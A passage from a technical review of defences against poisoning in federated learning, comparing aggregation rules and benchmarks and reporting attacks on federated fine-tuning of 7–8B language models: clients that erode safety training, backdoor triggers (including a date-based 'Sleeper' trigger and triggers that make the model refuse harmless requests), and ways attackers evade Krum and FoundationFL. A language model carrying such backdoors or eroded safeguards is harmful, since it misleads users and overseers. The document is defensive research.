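The server can use a 100 × 100 table instead of the d × d one, because a hundred updates span at most a hundred directions. It subtracts the average update from each update, then fills the table with the inner product of every pair. The two tables have the same non-zero eigenvalues, which measure the variance along the main directions, up to a common scale. Filling the smaller table takes about as much computation as computing all the distances. To remove a client, the server deletes one row and one column and adjusts for the new average, without going back to the updates.

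Choudhary and colleagues estimate that approximate methods take around n²d steps, which is 6.7 × 10¹³ for 100 clients and the full model. The bottleneck they describe is therefore serious when n is large, for instance when a server filters the gradients of many thousands of single examples, but much less serious for a federation of hospitals or banks. RandEigen's compression takes about 100 · d · 2,260, or 1.5 × 10¹⁵, steps in the same case, so it saves computation only when there are thousands of clients.

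*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for testing robust aggregation. The library includes working versions of two such rules, alongside Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and the coordinate median.

### When few clients change a parameter

A coordinate median returns zero wherever fewer than half the clients have changed a parameter. With ten clients, that means at most four values for the parameter are non-zero. When the ten values are sorted, the zeros are consecutive and there are at least six of them, so they always include the fifth and sixth values, whose average is the median.

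If three of ten clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and the other seven send 0, the plain mean is 0.3 and the median is 0. The trimmed mean with β = 0.2 drops 1.0, 1.1 and two of the zeros, leaving an average of 0.15. If only two clients had sent nonzero values, the trimmed mean would also be 0.

Suppose each of the ten clients sends only the largest 1% of its entries, and these fall in random places. The chance that at least five clients send the same parameter is about 2 in 100 million, so in an adapter with 16.8 million parameters, the median would change fewer than one on average. If clients send 10% of their entries, the chance rises to only 0.16%. These figures are a worst case, because real clients with similar tasks would pick overlapping entries. Even so, a server should check the overlap before combining this kind of compression with a median.

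Distance filters have a related problem when updates have no nonzero entries in the same positions. Such updates are at right angles to each other, and in the earlier example with eight honest hospitals, two identical malicious updates could then get the best Krum score.

Sparsity can also help the server if it is applied after averaging. In *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), clients clip their updates, and the server averages them, changes only the k parameters with the largest accumulated values, and saves the remaining values for later rounds. Because the server uses an average, a parameter that few clients update can still change eventually.

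Their proof limits how far poisoning can move the final model. Without sparsity the limit contains the factor

(1 + dc)^Λ

where c measures how strongly a change in the model alters the next gradient, and Λ is the sum of all the learning rates. With sparsity, 2k replaces d. If k is 1% of d, the number in the brackets becomes about 50 times smaller. The limit itself is far too loose to certify anything. For d = 7 million and Λ = 2, with the value c = 1/4 that the paper derives for a one-layer network, the factor falls from 3 trillion to 1.2 billion. So the proof gives a reason to prefer sparse updates, but it doesn't tell anyone how safe a particular model is. Panda and colleagues tested the method on models with 6 to 40 million parameters.

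The problem is harder in mixture-of-experts models, where few clients may train a given expert. As the earlier example showed, a median over all the clients never changes such an expert, while attackers may control a median over only the clients that changed it. Suppose that two of ten clients are malicious and that only one honest client's data reaches a certain expert. The attackers can send a change to this expert whatever their data looks like, so they make up 67% of the clients that changed it, although they are only 20% of the federation. The proofs for the median and the trimmed mean need an honest majority, so a server that counts only the clients that changed a block needs an honest majority among them for every block. Krum is stricter. It requires 2f + 2 < n for f attackers among n participants, so with two attackers each expert needs at least five honest clients. Norm clipping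 doesn't solve the problem either, because it limits the length of the whole update and an attacker can put all of that length into one expert.

How often attackers would outnumber honest clients on an expert depends on the routing. If ten of 100 clients are attackers and all ten train every expert, each expert needs at least 11 honest clients to outnumber them. A client with varied text probably reaches most experts, but one with a single narrow task may not. An experiment would have to report the number of honest clients per expert, because the overall share of attackers doesn't show whether honest clients outnumber them on each one.

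### Adapters that differ and do the same thing

Adapters with the same product BA can average to adapters with a different product. The earlier clients, with A = B = 1 and A = B = −1, were an extreme case. In a milder case, one client arrives at B = 1 and A = 2 and another at B = 2 and A = 1. Both products are 2, but the two adapters are √2 apart, and their averages, B = 1.5 and A = 1.5, have the product 2.25. FedAvg would therefore be wrong by 12.5% even if both clients were honest and agreed exactly on the product.

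The same freedom exists at any rank. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

so infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same effect, and some of them lie very far apart. In the single-number case, B = 100 and A = 0.02 also has the product 2.

Besides making honest clients look like outliers, this can let a malicious client distort the shared model. If a third, malicious client sends B = 2 and A = 2, each of its values also occurs in an honest adapter. It is only 1 away from each honest client, while the honest clients are √2 apart, so a distance filter would rank it as the most typical of the three. The median of the B values (1, 2 and 2) is 2, and so is the median of the A values. The shared model therefore gets the product 4, twice the honest clients' product, even though they are in the majority.

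In practice, the server reduces the ambiguity by sending every client the same A and B at the start of each round. Suppose two clients start from B = 1 and A = 1. One ends at B = 1.1 and A = 1.2, and the other at B = 1.2 and A = 1.1. Both products are 1.32, but the product of the averages is 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.3225. The clients differ by a tenth as much as in the earlier example, and the error is a hundredth as large. For two clients whose B values differ by x and whose A values differ by y, the size of the error is xy/4. Short local training keeps the error small, but many passes over very different data can make it large again.

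The first round is especially safe because B starts at zero and every client has the same A. While the changes are small, the change in BA is therefore almost exactly the change in B times the shared A. Freezing A throughout training, as FFA-LoRA does, removes the ambiguity unless the rows of A are linearly dependent, in which case different values of B can give the same product.

Unequal ranks cause a different problem. Suppose six of ten clients train at rank 4 and four at rank 8, and the server pads the smaller adapters with zeros. In the extra rows of A and columns of B, six of the ten values for each entry are then zero, so the median is zero and the clients with better hardware gain nothing from their higher rank. If the server instead takes the median over only the four larger adapters, and two of those come from attackers, honest clients no longer have a majority. A distance filter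 may also treat a client as an outlier only because its adapter is larger.

A server that compares products avoids most of this. It can find the distance between two products without writing either of them out, because their inner product is

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = trace((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ))

For rank-32 adapters, the two matrices in the inner brackets have at most 32 rows and columns. The formula also works when the adapters have different ranks. Multi-Krum needs only distances, so it could score clients this way. The server would still have to average the products it keeps, and their average usually has a higher rank than the individual adapters. The coordinate median needs the individual entries of every product, so it can't use this shortcut.

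### The error that differences between clients impose

The differences between honest clients discussed so far come only from chance or from how LoRA represents a change. Clients with different patients or different tasks would send different updates even with unlimited data, and these differences limit every aggregation rule that uses only the updates.

Suppose the model has a single parameter. Eight clients send −1 and two send +7. The server knows that up to two clients may be malicious. Two explanations fit:

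- The two clients that sent +7 are attackers. The honest average is −1.
- Those two are honest hospitals with unusual patients, and two of the eight clients that sent −1 are attackers. The honest average is (6 × (−1) + 2 × 7) / 8 = +1.

The server receives the same ten numbers under both explanations, so it must give the same answer. Any answer is off by at least 1 under at least one of them, and the server can't determine even the direction of the correct step. Krum and the median both return −1, which is correct under the first explanation but the opposite of the correct step under the second.

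The argument works for any number of clients. Let ζ² be the average squared distance of honest updates from their own average. With f attackers among n clients, no rule can guarantee a squared error below

f / (4(n − 2f)) · ζ²

In the example, ζ² under the second explanation is 12, and the formula gives 2/24 × 12 = 1. With ten clients and two attackers, the server cannot guarantee an error below 0.29ζ. Once ζ exceeds about 3.5 times the length of the honest average, the server cannot be sure of moving the model in the right direction.

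This bound does not depend on d. By this bound, a foundation model is harder to protect than a small model only if its clients differ more, relative to the average update. The bound therefore supports prediction 2 but not prediction 1. A server with its own trustworthy data, as in FLTrust, can do better because it has information beyond the clients' updates.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error that includes both effects. Its aggregation rule learns a weight for each client and can set the weights of suspicious clients to zero. For ten clients and two attackers, one part of the bound contains 4dσ² + 2H², where d is the number of model parameters, σ² is the random variation per parameter between clients, and H measures how far the clients' expected gradients point away from the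 common one. Model size multiplies only the first term. A further term, for the noise from training on small batches, vanishes as the batches grow, but larger batches don't reduce H. The proof also assumes that no attacker sends a longer update than the longest honest one, which the server has to enforce by clipping.

Differences between honest inputs can be reduced before the robust rule is applied. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy and colleagues, 2020) puts clients into random buckets, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. Buckets of two halve the variance of the honest inputs, and buckets of three cut it to a third. But one attacker can spoil a whole bucket. Ten clients in buckets of two make five averages, and two attackers may spoil two of these. Their share then rises from 20% to 40%, which the median can still tolerate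 but Krum cannot. With buckets of three, two attackers can control two of the four averages.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah et al., 2023) points out that random bucketing has no worst-case guarantee, because similar clients may land in the same bucket by chance, in which case bucketing hardly reduces the differences in that round. The paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. The number of inputs stays the same, so the attackers' share does not rise. In the paper's experiments, mixing estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing. It needs all the pairwise distances, but these are feasible to compute, as calculated above.

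In the example with −1 and +7, mixing leaves the eight common values at −1. Each +7 becomes the average of two +7s and six −1s, which is +1. The gap between the groups shrinks from 8 to 2, so a rule that would have made a large error now makes a smaller one. The median is still −1 after mixing, and also after bucketing in pairs, however the clients are paired. Neither method lets the server determine which of the two explanations is true.

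The same holds for FoundationFL, a defence from *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025). Despite its name, FoundationFL has nothing to do with foundation models. The server picks the client update that lies furthest from the extreme values, adds several copies of it to the pool, and then applies the median or the trimmed mean. The copies make the pool more uniform, so outliers have less influence. But they add no information about which clients are honest, so hospitals with unusual patients may lose influence along with the attackers.

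## How well the defences worked on small models

On small image classifiers, robust aggregation usually worked when clients held similar data and attackers used simple attacks. Many aggregation rules failed when either condition did not hold. Some of the problems that critics predict for foundation models therefore existed before federated fine-tuning, and a defence's failure on a language model is hard to interpret without knowing how the same defence performed on a small model.

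### Eight rules against five attacks

In most early papers, researchers tested their own defence on data and attacks they had chosen themselves. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) compared eight aggregation rules under the same conditions. It simulated 20 clients, five of them malicious. The clients trained a two-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a lightweight image transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

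The attackers tried random noise, reversed labels, reversed training steps, the Little Is Enough attack and inner product manipulation. In inner product manipulation, every attacker sends the average of the honest clients' updates multiplied by a negative number. Li and colleagues split the data either at random, so that all clients had similar data, or so unevenly that each client lacked some classes.

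The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when clients took 50 training steps per round. Random guessing would score 10%. ClippedClustering, the paper's own rule, clips the updates, sorts them into two groups by direction and averages the larger group.

| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Similar data, worst attack | Different data, no attack | Different data, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 80% | 10% | 63% | 10% |
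| Krum | 72% | 55% | 27% | 10% |
| Median | 81% | 65% | 58% | 17% |
| Trimmed mean | 81% | 61% | 63% | 19% |
| ClippedClustering | 80% | 63% | 63% | 24% |

When clients had similar data, all four defences prevented the collapse that plain averaging suffered. When clients had different data, none of the defences kept accuracy above 24% under its worst attack. Krum reached only 27% even without attackers, because it builds each new model from one client's update, and that client's data lacks some of the classes.

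Krum's worst result with similar data came from the milder version of inner product manipulation, in which the attackers send the honest average times −0.5. Five such updates among 20 shorten the plain average to 62.5% of the honest one but leave its direction unchanged. Plain averaging still reached 76% accuracy, while Krum fell to 55%. The five malicious updates are identical, which helps them in Krum's scoring, and when Krum picks one, the model moves backwards. Even a single attacker of this kind reduced Krum's accuracy by about 10%.

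The rules were more fragile when clients took one training step per round instead of 50. With different data, Krum and the median then scored 10% on CIFAR-10 with no attackers present. The trimmed mean scored 81% without attackers but 10% under every attack, while plain averaging kept 68% when the attackers reversed their labels. In that case the defence did more damage than the attack. (The 81% probably flatters the trimmed mean. In the digit experiments, its scores without attackers match those of plain averaging to the second decimal, so the server apparently trimmed nothing when it expected no attackers.)

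The strength of the Little Is Enough attack also depended on the number of local steps. When clients had similar data, the attack cut plain averaging's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10% with one step per round, but accuracy stayed at 78% with 50 steps. The attack keeps malicious updates within the random variation between honest ones, and Li and colleagues infer that more local steps reduce that variation. Larger batches also weakened the attack. Both results fit the earlier calculation that attackers have less room to hide when each client averages over more examples.

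### Seventeen defences in 2,040 settings

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran a much larger benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences. They trained LeNet-5 (about 60,000 parameters) on MNIST, and ResNet-18 (about 11 million) on CIFAR-10. They also varied the number of local steps and the similarity of the clients' data, which gave 2,040 combinations in total.

The table below averages results over attacks, both kinds of data and both training procedures. The accuracy columns cover attacks meant to ruin the model, so higher is better. The success columns cover backdoors and other attacks with a chosen target, so lower is better.

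| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62% | 57% | 77% | 58% |
| Multi-Krum | 57% | 65% | 33% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 59% | 62% | 69% | 62% |
| Median | 73% | 69% | 42% | 55% |
| Norm clipping | 78% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% | 18% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% | 46% |

No rule was best at everything. FLTrust kept the highest accuracy, but almost half of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 still worked against it. FLTrust also had favourable conditions, because the server's clean data came from the same distribution as the clients' data. Multi-Krum stopped most backdoors on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it kept less accuracy than plain averaging. Bucketing followed by Krum did worst, with 38.5% accuracy on MNIST, perhaps because attackers spoiled a larger share of the buckets than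 Krum tolerates.

The benchmark allows a crude check on the effect of model size, since ResNet-18 is almost 200 times as large as LeNet-5. With the larger network, attack success fell from 33% to 9% under Multi-Krum but rose from 19% to 46% under FLTrust. The images also differed between the two networks, so these figures neither support nor refute the prediction that robust rules protect larger models less well.

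How much clients' data can differ before a defence fails seems to depend on how the clients train. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when clients' data differ, but their own results don't support so broad a claim. With ResNet-18 and one local step per round, Multi-Krum's average accuracy under attacks meant to ruin the model fell from 67% with similar data to 46% with different data. With several local passes per round, it fell only from 73.6% to 71.5%, and the accuracy of the median and trimmed mean hardly changed. The defences still failed with several passes in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but those split the data much more unevenly.

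The benchmark is also relevant to Ren and colleagues' claim that the amount of computation an attack needs will protect foundation models from being ruined. The Fang attack, one of the strongest overall, does need a slow search, and took 97 times as long as normal training on LeNet-5. But Zhang and colleagues rank random noise and sign flipping (sending the update with its signs reversed) alongside it, and both need little computation.

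### What happens when researchers correct the tests

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and identified six weaknesses in how they run experiments:

- About 30% rely on MNIST, which is so easy that attacks do little damage even under a weak defence.
- About half give all clients similar data.
- About 40% use one local step per round, so training is slow and attackers get many rounds.
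- Only 24% simulate a large population of devices, such as phones, of which a few take part in each round.
- About 40% use simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed labels.
- Only 4% report how well the model works for individual clients.

They also note that the evaluations rely exclusively on image classification, even though language models are now so common.

To see how much these choices matter, the researchers re-tested three defences, usually with 20% malicious clients. On MNIST, their attack hardly affected a model trained with FedAvg and protected by the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, the same attack reduced accuracy by up to 50%. Someone who had tested only on MNIST would have wrongly attributed the model's robustness to the defence rather than the dataset.

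The clearest evidence on how differences between clients affect defences comes from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. Khan and colleagues made the clients' data more different while keeping the network and the trimmed mean fixed. Without an attack, accuracy fell only from 88% to 86%. Under attack, it fell from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack lowered it to 51%. This supports the prediction that, at a fixed model size, robust rules get worse as honest clients' data diverges. It also shows that accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

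How researchers create those differences also matters. One common method sorts clients into groups and gives everyone in a group nearly the same mix of classes. At this method's most uneven setting, the trimmed mean scored 75% under the same attack that reduced it to 59% in the result above. Updates from honest clients with nearly identical data form tight clusters, which makes malicious updates easier to spot. Updates from hospitals with different patients might not cluster this way.

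FLDetector, another of the three defences, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It caught every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's handwriting. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack specifically against FLDetector. In all but one of the settings they tried, some attackers escaped detection.

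Some corrections made the system look safer. An earlier digit experiment used one step per round for 2,000 rounds, and the attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. With FedAvg, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack reduced it only to 96% because attackers had less time to do damage. If clients can fine-tune a pretrained model in a few dozen rounds, they may get the same benefit, at least against attackers who want to ruin the model.

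The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack by using stored updates from every client and every round. For a small digit-recognition network with 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, these updates took up about 200 gigabytes, or 2 megabytes each. Storing the same number of rank-32 adapters for LLaMA-7B would take 3.4 terabytes, and storing full updates would take more than 1,300 terabytes. Model size is therefore an obstacle for a defence that keeps the whole history. The stored history also didn't help much in this case. With the same number of real client updates, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with only the honest clients reached about 80%.

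New papers still have some of these weaknesses. In *LIBRA*, Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026) propose calculating Krum's distances from a short summary of each client's model instead of from the updates. They tested this on image networks with 29,130 to 4.9 million parameters, gave all clients similar data and left adaptive attacks to future work. For ten classes, the summary has 10 × 10 = 100 numbers. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would have about a billion, 60 times as many as the rank-32 adapter. The method would therefore add computation instead of saving it, as it does on small classifiers, unless someone redesigned the summary. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) complain that differences in datasets, attacks and metrics still make defences hard to compare.

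### How much depends on the attacker

Khan and colleagues call random noise and sign flipping weak attacks, while Zhang and colleagues rank them among the strongest. Both can be right, because Zhang and colleagues average over 17 defences, some of which do little to limit large updates. Noise can be useless against a defence that limits them. In the 2023 comparison, with similar data and 50 local steps, Krum scored 72% on CIFAR-10 both with the noise attack and without it. An operator can't use an average over many defences to judge what an attacker could achieve against the one in use.

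In *Bypassing Krum*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) measured how much knowing the defence can help an attacker. They trained an image network with 0.27 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and three of the ten were malicious, the most that Krum's proof allows. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Multi-Krum |
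|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor, scaled up | 98.5% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| Constrain-and-scale, a stealthier attack from 2018 | 100% | 76.0% | 99.5% |
| Attack designed against Krum | 95.6% | 100% | 99.7% |

Testing only the first attack would have given the misleading impression that Krum and Multi-Krum almost eliminate backdoors. Attackers did not need the new method against Multi-Krum, since the one from 2018 worked almost every time. Under Krum, clean accuracy was higher with the Krum-aware attack (92%) than with the ordinary one (84%), so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect an attack. The clean accuracies seem high for such a small network, so the large gap between the attacks is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

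The attackers knew that the server used Krum or Multi-Krum, but they did not see the honest clients' updates. If Krum fails against an adaptive attack on a language model, the model's size need not be the cause, because Krum can fail in the same way on a network tens of thousands of times smaller. Only a comparison that uses equally strong attacks on the small and large models could show an effect of size.

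### The case for keeping the old rules

Fang and colleagues accept that attackers can defeat the median and the trimmed mean, but they argue that designing new aggregation rules only prolongs an expensive arms race. They report that FoundationFL, their method of adding copies of one client's update, clearly outperforms existing defences in tests on six datasets, with 12 attacks and ten aggregation rules.

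They assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every client's update but cannot see the copies, because these exist only on the server. This protection is weak because the server copies the update furthest from the extreme values, and anyone who knows all the updates and the procedure can work out which one that is.

An attacker could also try to influence which value the server copies. Suppose the model has one parameter, eight honest clients send values between 0.8 and 1.2, and two attackers send 20 and 40. The extremes are 0.8 and 40. The value 20 is at least 19.2 away from both, while every honest value is within 0.4 of the lower one, so the server copies 20. The median of the original ten values is about 1.05. With five copies of 20 added, honest values still make up eight of the 15 inputs, and the median is 1.2. With six copies, half of the 16 inputs are malicious, and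 the median rises to 10.6. Adding fewer copies reduces this danger but also does less to make the pool uniform, which is the method's purpose.

The results support the claim that an old rule can do better when the server first makes the rule's inputs more alike. They don't show that the rule is then safe from an attacker who knows how the server does this.

### Are deployed systems safer than the experiments suggest?

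Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that laboratory tests exaggerate the danger to production systems. As Khan and colleagues describe the argument, tests often assume that attackers control 20% of clients, but compromising that share of a large phone network would cost too much. With a realistic share, attacks do far less damage. (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr are also among the authors of the later audit.)

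The audit also includes an experiment with text from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The researchers treated each of its roughly 340,000 users as a client, and a server trained a small recurrent network with 50 clients per round. The attack did serious damage when attackers controlled 20% of the clients, which would mean hijacking more than 60,000 devices. It had no measurable effect when they controlled less than 2%, even though the server used plain averaging.

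This is encouraging for phone networks, but it doesn't make plain averaging safe, because a single client can still control the average. The Stack Overflow experiment used an attack from work that targets the trimmed mean, the median and Krum, so it was not necessarily the strongest attack on a server with no defence. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that limits the size of each step, which may have weakened the attack. In the 2022 experiments, attacks on plain averaging had some effect on three other datasets even when only 0.01% of clients were malicious.

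The production argument is also weaker for small federations. In a group of ten hospitals, one compromised member is 10% of the clients, and it normally takes part in every round. In a group of 100 banks, one compromised member is 1%, which is closer to the low shares in the argument. Organisations with their own servers are more likely than phones to have the hardware to fine-tune a model with billions of parameters, so federated foundation models may be most common where the argument is weakest.

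Khan et al. and Zhang et al. name the same three deployments of federated learning: Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit scoring at the Chinese bank WeBank. Neither list includes a federated foundation model. All the attacks in the experiments above were simulated, so they don't show how often anyone has tried to poison a real system. Backdoors are hard to notice, so an operator that has never noticed an attack has only weak evidence that its system is safe.

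## Tests of existing poisoning defences on large language models

Several groups have run the old aggregation rules on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The rules usually failed, but some worked, and model size was often not the most likely reason for a failure. Most of these tests come from papers that propose a new defence and use the old rules as baselines, so the researchers had little reason to tune them well. But the attacks were not adapted to the rules, and a rule that fails against such an attack would probably do no better against an adaptive one.

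### Clients that teach a model to comply

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) published the first attack on the safety training of a federated language model in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. A malicious client follows the protocol but trains on examples of complying with harmful requests. The client can take these examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset of answers that people labelled safe or unsafe, or generate them with another language model.

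Ten clients, three of them malicious, each used 500 examples to train adapters for Llama2-7B. The server picked three clients at random in each of 100 rounds. The researchers then tested the model on harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. The safety scores below are the percentage of answers that string matching counted as safe, so higher is better.

When the honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the attack reduced the safety score from 82.9 to 49.8. The score was 48.7 with the median, 46.0 with the trimmed mean and 55.4 with Krum. It was 56.0 with DnC, which removes the clients whose updates lie furthest out in the direction of greatest variation. The model's helpfulness score barely changed, from 4.19 to 4.14, so monitoring helpfulness alone would not have revealed the attack.

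According to the paper's abstract, the best improvement from an old defence was 4 percentage points, but the paper's tables contain larger ones. In one setting, the honest clients trained on WildChat, another collection of chatbot conversations, and the attackers trained on generated examples. DnC raised the score there from 30.6 to 45.6, still far below the 79.0 the model reached without attackers.

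Ye and colleagues argue that the server can hardly tell malicious clients from honest ones by their updates. Honest clients teach the model to answer ordinary questions directly and in detail, and malicious clients teach it to answer harmful questions in the same way, so both kinds of training change the model similarly. To check this, the researchers compared the directions of ten updates in the last round, four of them from attackers, and found no clusters. Krum gave two honest clients zero weight. (Four attackers among ten is one more than Krum's proof allows.)

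### The same rules on two newer models

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Safe-FedLLM*. Again, three of the ten clients were malicious, and three clients took part in each round. The table shows safety scores when the attackers trained on BeaverTails. The column headings give the model and the honest clients' data.

| Rule | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen, WildChat |
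|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 90.8 | 84.8 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| Plain averaging | 51.7 | 49.4 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 46.0 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 47.5 | 60.4 | 65.8 |
| DnC | 60.0 | 48.7 | 80.6 | 76.5 |
| FLAME | 52.5 | 43.5 | 77.9 | 75.0 |

On Llama, Multi-Krum recovered only about a fifth of the lost safety with LMSYS-Chat, and all four defences scored below plain averaging with WildChat. The defences did better on Qwen, where DnC recovered more than half of the loss with LMSYS-Chat. The two models are about the same size, and the clients, data and attack were the same, so size can't explain the difference.

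The length of the updates cannot explain the failures on Llama either, because the clients trained 3.4 million parameters, fewer than the 5 million in the FedAvg text network from 2016.

WildChat may be harder to defend because training on it makes the model less safe even without attackers. On a second measure, in which another language model judges the answers, 76% of Llama's answers were rated safe after attacker-free training on LMSYS-Chat, but only 54% after the same training on WildChat. If honest clients push the model somewhat towards unsafe answers, they are harder for a filter to separate from attackers.

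The number of clients per round also put the old rules at a disadvantage. When the server draws three clients at random from seven honest and three malicious ones, the chances are:

- 29% that no attacker takes part
- 53% that one does
- 18% that two or three do

Attackers outnumber honest clients in about 18 of 100 rounds, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can protect the model in those rounds. With three clients, Krum's proof holds only if none of them is an attacker. The trimmed mean would remove 30% of the three values from each end, which is 0.9 of a value. If the server rounds this down, it removes nothing, which might explain why the trimmed mean and plain averaging score almost the same on Llama.

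Sampling is only part of the explanation. The median can tolerate one attacker among three clients, so it had an honest majority in 82% of the rounds run by Ye and colleagues. Even so, it recovered at most about a fifth of the lost safety in their four settings, and in one of them it scored slightly below plain averaging. With one attacker, the median of three values is either the attacker's value or the honest value closest to it. The attacker can therefore shift each parameter slightly in its direction, and these shifts add up over many parameters and rounds.

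Increasing the number of clients didn't solve the problem either. With 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, Ye and colleagues measured a safety score of 37.3 under plain averaging, 45.2 under Krum and 46.5 under DnC, compared with 79.2 without an attack. A few attackers can do most of the damage. In Tao and colleagues' tests, two malicious clients out of ten lowered Llama's score from 90.8 to 60.8, and five lowered it to 45.8.

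### Can the server tell the updates apart?

Tao and colleagues disagree with the claim that malicious updates look like honest ones. They plotted the changes to the adapter matrix B in the model's first layer, and those from malicious and honest clients formed separate groups. Their defence relies on this separation and uses a linear classifier, which they train in advance on labelled examples of both kinds.

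Both findings can be right. As calculated earlier, an attacker can hide a long shift from a filter that compares distances. A server that knows the shift's direction can easily detect it, because honest updates vary much less along any single direction than they do overall. Labelled examples provide that direction, which a distance filter like Krum does not have.

Two assumptions failed in these experiments: that honest clients have a majority in every round, and that malicious updates lie further from the centre than honest ones. Neither failure requires a large model. An experiment could easily test the first failure by letting all ten clients take part in every round.

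### Backdoors and clients that agree too closely

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-tested FLAME with all ten clients taking part in every round. Four of the clients were malicious, so the honest ones always had a majority. The paper also tested FreqFed, which applies a frequency transform to each client's parameters, keeps the low frequencies, clusters the results and averages the largest group.

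The clients trained adapters for three models, Llama2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their data differed in the length of the texts. Each attacker poisoned half of its own data and scaled its update up by only 20%. The researchers tried five backdoors:

- **BadNets** uses one nonsense word as its trigger.
- **MTBA** uses any one of three words.
- **CTBA** requires all three words together.
- **VPI** uses a phrase that names a topic.
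- **Sleeper** uses a date.

The table shows how often some of these backdoors worked. The attacker wanted the model either to respond with insults (negative sentiment) or to refuse harmless requests (refusal).

| Model and goal | Backdoor | Plain averaging | FLAME | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, negative sentiment | CTBA | 92% | 84% | 94% |
| Llama, negative sentiment | BadNets | 71% | 77% | 66% |
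| Mistral, refusal | VPI | 39% | 5% | 1% |
| Mistral, refusal | Sleeper | 41% | 53% | 12% |
| Mistral, refusal | MTBA | 22% | 12% | 84% |

The filters almost eliminated the VPI backdoor on Mistral but had almost no effect on CTBA on Llama. Mean attack success across all five backdoors for negative sentiment on Llama was 68% with plain averaging, 74% with FLAME and 72% with FreqFed. For refusal on Mistral, the means were 32%, 26% and 30%. Each figure in the table comes from about 100 test prompts, so gaps of a few points mean little, but FreqFed's range from 1% to 84% on one model is far too wide to be sampling noise.

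Chen and colleagues also tried to make the models answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. These runs are weak evidence about backdoors because the attack worked about as well without the trigger. With BadNets and plain averaging, Llama complied with 48% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 44% of those that didn't. The attackers had weakened the model's safety training in general, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, and neither filter prevented this.

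### Why the filters removed the wrong clients

The detection rates explain much of this. For negative sentiment on Llama, FLAME removed an average of 19% of malicious updates and 50% of honest ones, while FreqFed removed 23% and 52%. (The paper gives FLAME's average for malicious updates as 15.94%, but the five rates it lists average 19.0%.)

With four attackers and six honest clients, FLAME kept on average about 3.2 attackers and 3.0 honest clients per round. This raised the attackers' share of clients from 40% to 52%, whereas removing clients at random would have left it at 40% on average.

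FLAME relies on honest updates forming one dense group. In these experiments, the attackers' updates were often the most similar to each other, because the attackers all trained towards the same backdoor. In one example from Chen and colleagues, every pair of attackers' updates had a cosine similarity above 0.8, while the honest updates were scattered. In another, the honest updates were also close together.

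A majority of ten clients is at least six. If the updates from four attackers lie close together and those from the six honest clients are scattered, the densest group of six probably consists of the four attackers and two honest clients. A filter that keeps this group removes none of the attackers and four of the six honest clients, or 67%. FreqFed came close to this with the CTBA backdoor, removing 1% of malicious updates and 62% of honest ones.

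Ren and colleagues partly predicted this when they warned that honest updates might lie too far apart to compare. The result also resembles the extreme example in which Krum picked one of two identical attackers, although a cosine below 0.8 is still far from a right angle. But the clients here all worked on similar tasks, so a clustering filter can go wrong even when clients' tasks are not very different.

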